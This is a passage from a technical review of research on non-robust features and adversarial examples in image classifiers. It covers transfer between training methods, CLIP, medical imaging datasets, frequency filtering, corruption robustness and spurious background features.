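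The results depend heavily on the starting image. When the start was noise, features from the masked model were almost as useful to contrastive learning (21.65%) as to masked modelling itself (22.19%). When it was a photograph, the figures were 9.29% for contrastive learning and 32.80% for masked modelling. One plausible reason is that a contrastive encoder can match two crops of a photograph by the visible object, without using a faint pattern, while noise contains no object to match. Masked modelling may do worse with noise because the model can't predict the hidden part from the visible part, and so has little to learn from. The main comparison started from photographs, which may have lowered the contrastive result.

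He et al. also found that small perturbations can have a large effect on contrastive training. They trained an encoder and adjusted its training images at the same time, both to lower the contrastive loss, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on the changes to the images. The perturbations gave new encoders an easy way to do well on the contrastive task without learning what the images showed. Accuracy with SimCLR fell from 91.8% to 44.9%, while random noise within the same limit reduced it only to 90.4%. With two other contrastive methods, accuracy fell from about 92% to 55.1% (MoCo) and 59.6% (BYOL).

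The damage carried over to other datasets. An encoder trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images reached 43.1% accuracy on clean STL-10 photographs, compared with 78.2% for one trained on the originals. He and colleagues also report that their perturbations harm supervised models, so some patterns affect both contrastive and supervised training. But these patterns lower accuracy on real images. They show that contrastive encoders can pick up faint signals, while only the 60.02% result shows that such signals can be useful.

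### Transfer of perturbations between training methods

If models trained by different methods rely on different non-robust features, a perturbation computed against one should rarely fool another. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In one test, they attacked a supervised and a contrastive ResNet-18, each with both the supervised and the contrastive loss, within an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other. This was partly because they computed the contrastive attack using random image alterations and a projector, a small extra network that contrastive training places on top of the encoder. The next table shows how classification accuracy changed when they removed these parts.

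| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.51% |
| Contrastive loss, with alterations and projector | 70.31% |
| Contrastive loss, with alterations only | 71.09% |
| Contrastive loss, with projector only | 70.21% |
| Contrastive loss alone | 59.76% |
| Moving the representation away from the original | 33.20% |
| Supervised loss | 0.78% |

The full contrastive attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by eight points. The attack that simply moved the representation, without using labels, lowered it by 45. Li and colleagues therefore accept that the distinction between training methods is not absolute.

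In the other test, they used the supervised loss throughout and varied the encoder. They put a linear classifier on each encoder and tested the adversarial images made for each one on all the others. Perturbations transferred well among three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods. The masked and diffusion models also had different architectures, so those comparisons don't separate the effect of architecture from that of training method. The comparison between supervised and contrastive encoders is cleaner because both were ResNets, and transfer was poor there too.

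This narrows the original explanation of transfer. Shared non-robust features can still explain why a perturbation fools several supervised networks, but which features the networks share depends on the training method as well as the photographs.

### Vision-language models

Many newer image models learn from captions. CLIP, a widely used example from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give a photograph and its caption similar representations. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class, without having trained on those classes.

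CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels, but it is still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *Robust CLIP* (2024) tested several versions of the model on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using two of the attacks in AutoAttack. The original CLIP failed completely at both perturbation limits. Fine-tuning it on perturbed ImageNet photographs without their labels made it more robust. On the other datasets, this reduced accuracy on unmodified images less than a similar defence that used the labels. A model can therefore learn non-robust features without class labels, and can also become less dependent on them without class labels.

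*As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) compared how well perturbations transfer from image encoders with the same architecture but different training. Perturbations computed on CLIP-style encoders fooled other models much more often than those computed on encoders trained for classification. The paper attributes this to non-robust features that the other models share. However, those models were built on top of CLIP and inherited its encoder or something close to it, so good transfer is expected. The result therefore need not contradict the poor transfer that Li and colleagues found, and it is weak evidence about independently trained models.

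Neither result shows whether CLIP's fragile patterns help to recognise objects. Nakkiran's examples showed that a model can be easy to fool because of bugs alone. Applying the 2019 test to CLIP would require building a dataset from CLIP's own perturbations and training a new encoder on it from scratch. The nearest equivalent is the small contrastive experiment by Li and colleagues, in which fragile patterns were useful.

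### Which features count as real

Li and colleagues call a feature truly useful only if it helps under several training methods. The 2019 definition requires only that a feature correlate with the correct label in natural images, which doesn't depend on the training method. The supervised ratio of 0.914 on CIFAR-10 is evidence that non-robust features are useful in that sense, regardless of the results for the other three methods.

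Taking the lowest ratio also produces odd results. Contrastive training with random colour changes teaches an encoder to ignore colour. If the task were to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, colour would have low cross-paradigm usefulness, even though it is visible and predicts the answer. Adding another training method to the comparison can lower the value but never raise it, so a feature that counted as "real" could stop counting as one.

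"Shortcut" is also slightly misleading, because it usually means a pattern that works on the training data but fails on new images, such as a hospital's marking on its X-rays. The non-robust features in these experiments worked on unmodified test photographs, at least when those came from the same source as the originals.

The cross-method test tells us more about how widely the features view applies. Crawford and colleagues used retrained copies to tell features from bugs, but the copies all shared a training method, so agreement between them can't show whether any learner would find a pattern or only supervised networks tend to find it. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that many of the patterns are ones that only supervised networks tend to find.

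Even for a supervised network, a pattern that helps on average can mislead on particular photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. Only the standard model classified 5,002 of them correctly, and only the robust model classified another 2,140 correctly. They attribute the standard model's errors on those 2,140 to non-robust patterns that point to the wrong class. Any two separately trained models disagree on some images, so such patterns probably caused fewer than 2,140 errors. The patterns also seem to depend on the rest of the photograph, because moving the fine detail of a misclassified image onto a correctly classified one transferred the wrong answer only 0.17% of the time.

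## Medical scans, filtered photographs and shifted test images

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained and tested on everyday photographs from the same collection. Even CIFAR-10.1, the newer test set, closely resembles the original. Later studies look for useful non-robust features in medical scans and unperturbed photographs. They also measure how classifiers that rely on such features perform when the test images change.

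### Five medical datasets

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small biomedical images that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe in *MedMNIST v2*. The tasks are:

- PathMNIST: nine types of tissue in slides from colorectal cancer patients
- PneumoniaMNIST: pneumonia or normal in children's chest X-rays
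- OctMNIST: four diagnoses in scans of the retina
- OrganSMNIST: eleven organs in slices of CT scans
- BreastMNIST: malignant or not in breast ultrasound images

For each task, the team trained a source model, a wide 16-layer network called WRN-16-8, on images of 32 by 32 pixels. They built the random-target dataset from the training images this model classified correctly, using 100 PGD steps and an L-infinity limit of 4/255. They then trained a new network of the same design from scratch on that dataset.

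The results are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on the individual classes, so a network that always gives the most common answer scores no better than chance. On unmodified test images, the new networks reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50%. They also clearly beat chance on the other three tasks, and still did when the team raised the limit to 8/255.

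Random targets allow robust feature leakage, and Mouton and colleagues did not run a shifted-target version to measure it. An L-infinity change of 4/255 to every value of a colour image has an L2 size of about 0.87. The limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.5, so leakage could be larger here and may account for some of the 59.24% on PathMNIST.

Leakage may not explain the PneumoniaMNIST result. Mouton and colleagues write that the perturbed dataset would appear to a specialist "unchanged but mislabeled", which suggests that the target always differed from the true class. With only two classes, a random wrong class is always the other class, so the random-target dataset would also be a shifted-target one, and leakage could not produce 81.62%. This argument fails if the true class was allowed as a target.

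The team tried 32 combinations of training settings per task and kept the one with the best validation accuracy, which may also have helped a little. They built the perturbed dataset from training images only, so the validation images presumably kept their true labels. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, had avoided using true labels to decide when to stop training.

PathMNIST's test images come from a different clinical centre than its training images, according to Yang and colleagues, so they allow a test that CIFAR-10's could not. *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* reports that the training images come from 86 slides held in a national tumour biobank and a hospital archive in Mannheim, and the test images from 25 slides collected for a separate study and held in the same biobank. So at least some of what the new network learned from the perturbations also worked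 on tissue from another group of patients.

### Corrupted medical scans

Mouton and colleagues also trained networks that rely mainly on robust features. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when the network's predictions for an image and its perturbed copy differ. They then tested both kinds of network on *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), a set of artificially corrupted test images. The corruptions imitate faults of each type of scanner at five levels of severity. For tissue slides, they include blur, altered brightness, stain deposits and air bubbles.

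| Dataset | Training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

On ordinary images, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points across the five tasks. On corrupted images, it raised accuracy in every task except PneumoniaMNIST. The gain was 33 points on OctMNIST, where the standard network scored barely above the 25% chance level. Most of the networks trained only on non-robust features also fell to just above chance on corrupted images, but the PneumoniaMNIST network still performed strongly.

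Mouton and colleagues conclude that non-robust features raise accuracy on familiar images and lower it on changed ones. The second half of this conclusion is less certain, because adversarial training does more than change which features the network uses. It also trains the network on many slightly altered images, and any training on altered images might help with corrupted ones. Di Salvo and colleagues found that training a ResNet-18 on simulated corruptions made it better at handling kinds of corruption it had not seen. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that such training could shrink the gap.

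### Fine detail without perturbations

Another kind of experiment filters images by frequency instead of using adversarial perturbations. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and colour, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. A high-pass filter removes the low frequencies, and a low-pass filter removes the high ones.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered photographs. When only high frequencies were left, the photographs looked almost blank to people, but accuracy was above 50%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. When only the lowest frequencies were left, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was still above 30%.

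There is no source model here and every label is correct, so neither leakage nor distillation can explain the 50%. The patterns were already in the photographs, which supports the least likely-sounding part of the features view, that natural images contain highly predictive patterns people overlook.

The result with filtered photographs doesn't show that those patterns are non-robust in the 2019 sense. An attacker can erase any pattern with an L2 size below ε by subtracting it, so faint enough detail meets the definition, but the result doesn't establish that the filtered detail was that faint. People can't see the detail partly because its contrast is low. Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values to make it visible in print, and a network can do such rescaling itself.

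Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a much weaker result on CIFAR-10 with a harder test. They trained a ResNet-18 on high-frequency images but tested it on ordinary ones. Test accuracy was 20.0% at the mildest filter setting. At three stronger settings it was between 9.2% and 12.8%, about chance, although accuracy on the training images was above 93% each time. Networks trained on low frequencies scored 62% to 77% on the same test.

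The difference probably comes from what the network could learn to ignore during training. High-pass images contain no broad areas of colour, so a network trained on them doesn't learn to ignore these areas, which in an ordinary photograph are much stronger than the detail it learned to use. With random targets, the network trains on complete photographs and learns to disregard their visible content, which it can still do at test time.

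High-frequency and non-robust are also different properties. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations computed on a standard model were spread across the whole frequency range, although they had more fine detail than natural photographs do. The model was also sensitive to added waves of all but the very lowest frequencies. Filtering out fine detail therefore does not make a classifier robust.

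### Superficial statistics

Yin and colleagues see these results as part of a general problem. Photographs contain many patterns that correlate with the label, including colours, textures and fine detail, and some of these disappear when conditions change. The paper cites an extreme example in which a single pixel added to each MNIST image marks the correct digit. A network can learn to rely on that pixel and then fail when it is missing.

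On this view, non-robust features are one case of reliance on superficial statistics, and an adversarial perturbation is a change of conditions chosen to do the most harm. Errors close to an image then become less surprising. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a theorem about Gaussian noise to make this precise. If a classifier is wrong on a share p of the noisy copies of an image, then at least half of those copies lie within

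σ · |Φ⁻¹(p)|

of an error, provided p is below one half. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

For example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, where the noise has σ = 0.1 on each of the image's 3,072 values. The noise has a typical L2 length of about 5.5 (0.1 × √3072), but half of the noisy copies are within about 0.23 (0.1 × 2.33) of an error. The theorem holds for every classifier, whatever features it uses, so the closeness of errors is not by itself evidence of useful non-robust features, which has to come from training on the perturbed images.

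Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result in their reply to critics, saying it complements their claim that models use predictive features even when people can't make sense of them. They agreed that small pixel changes are only a small part of what a model should withstand, and added that finding more kinds of useful features that people can't understand would strengthen their case. They disagreed about what had been obvious beforehand, saying that most researchers had regarded sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would remove and had not linked it to useful patterns.

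### What adversarial training does to fog and noise

If non-robust features are only one kind of superficial pattern, a model trained to avoid them may rely more on the others. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test set at five severities. The table shows some of the results, averaged over severities.

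| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Average of all corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on average, mostly with noise and some kinds of blur, but lowered it considerably under fog and reduced contrast. In the mildest fog, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points, close to the usual drop on clean images. It fell from 76.58% to 44.17% in the thickest fog, and from 85.66% to 55.29% under the most severe loss of contrast. The contrast figures are sometimes mistakenly quoted for fog.

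Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Relative to the content of a natural photograph, noise mostly changes fine detail (high frequencies), while fog and contrast mostly change broad areas (low frequencies). Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad areas, so it improves accuracy on noisy images but reduces it on images with fog or altered contrast. Their direct test supported this. When they added noise of L2 size 8 at only the very lowest frequencies, the standard model made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained model did far better.

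Frequency doesn't explain everything, though. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26% instead of rising. The best results came from AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations that other researchers had tuned only for accuracy on clean images. It raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86%, even after the team removed the transformations that resembled the test corruptions.

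These results make it harder to generalise from the medical ones. The OctMNIST corruptions are JPEG compression, pixelation, speckle noise, two kinds of blur and reduced contrast. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training helps with some of these six and hurts with others, for an average gain of only about 3 points, compared with 33 on the retinal scans. The severities differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the benefit clearly depends on the images as well as the type of corruption.

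### Backgrounds and other visible shortcuts

Corruptions such as noise damage both the object and its surroundings. Test images can also differ from training images by showing a familiar object in an unfamiliar place, which breaks a link between background and class that the model may have relied on. Background features linked to a class in this way are called spurious. They can be visible and hard to perturb, so a spurious feature can also be robust.

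Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can encourage the use of spurious features. A small example shows why. Suppose an object coordinate and a background coordinate both equal the label y in the training data, and a linear classifier adds them up with weights w. An L2 attack of size ε lowers the score by ε times the L2 length of w:

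- With weights (1, 0), the classifier uses only the object. The score for an image with y = 1 drops from 1 to 1 − ε.
- With weights (0.5, 0.5), it uses both. The score drops from 1 to 1 − 0.71ε.

Using the background makes the classifier harder to attack, because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between two coordinates. But if the object appears on the wrong background, this classifier's score is zero and it can only guess. An L-infinity attacker can change both coordinates by the full ε, which lowers the score by ε whether or not the classifier uses the background. Against that attacker, using the background doesn't help unless the background feature is larger in scale than the object feature.

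The team tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds, angles and rotations. Because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, the team divided each model's accuracy on the new images by its ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, this ratio was lower for adversarially trained models than for standard ones. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to ImageNet photographs, the ratio was roughly the same for all the models.

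The team also compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, and one trained against L2 attacks of size 5 lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten models trained against L2 attacks had a larger gap than the standard models, but only five of the ten trained against L-infinity attacks did, as we would expect from the example.

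Adversarial training can also help under distribution shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a model with Gaussian features and finds that L-infinity perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious feature when its link to the label is only moderately strong. Even when the link is strong, they can help if the genuine feature separates the classes more clearly. The paper's experiments used only synthetic data. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit on recordings of birds.

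The corruptions in MedMNIST-C leave any link between background and diagnosis intact, so they can't reveal failures that occur when that link changes. In medicine, a hospital's markings can act as a shortcut to the diagnosis, so a robust network that withstands blurred X-rays could still fail on X-rays from another hospital. Mouton and colleagues note that tests on independently collected scans remain to be done.

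### Errors on unmodified photographs

The photographs on which Zhang and colleagues compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 were neither corrupted nor moved to a new setting. The two models' answers divide them into four groups:

| Group | Standard model | Robust model | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 33,071 |
| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 5,002 |
| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 2,140 |
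| Uninformative | Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 |

The "natural jammers" are the misleading non-robust patterns proposed as the cause of the jammed group. This group made up 3% to 5.3% of the photographs for each of 17 robust models with different designs and training limits.

To test the explanation, the researchers removed fine detail with a low-pass filter. This raised the standard model's accuracy on the jammed photographs to 31.8%. In the spurious group, where the model's success should depend on non-robust patterns, a stronger filter cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest also raised accuracy in the jammed group and lowered it in the spurious group.

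The opposite directions are less informative than they seem because the groups were chosen so that the standard model starts at 0% in one and 100% in the other. Any change to its answers can only raise the first figure or lower the second. Comparing two separately trained standard models would show how much of the effect comes from this selection, but the study does not include this control.

The same filter reduced the standard model's accuracy in the common group to 85.1%. It corrected the model's classifications of about 680 jammed photographs but caused errors on about 4,900 common ones. Even if jammers cause many of the errors in the jammed group, fine detail helps this classifier far more often than it hurts.

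Zhang and colleagues propose that a jammer works only when its fine detail lines up with the particular shapes in its photograph, which they call spectral-spatial locking. Their main evidence is that fine detail moved to another photograph produced the same wrong answer there barely more often than chance. But the standard model already classified the receiving photographs correctly, and they kept their own broad shapes and colours. These may have outweighed the new detail whether or not locking occurs.

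The jammed group also changes easily. Cropping 2% of the image from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the group and added 873 others. Groups defined with different architectures typically shared less than 15% of their combined photographs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small changes redistribute the errors without reducing them. We would also expect this turnover if many of these photographs lie close to a decision boundary, where a slight shift in either model's output changes the answer.
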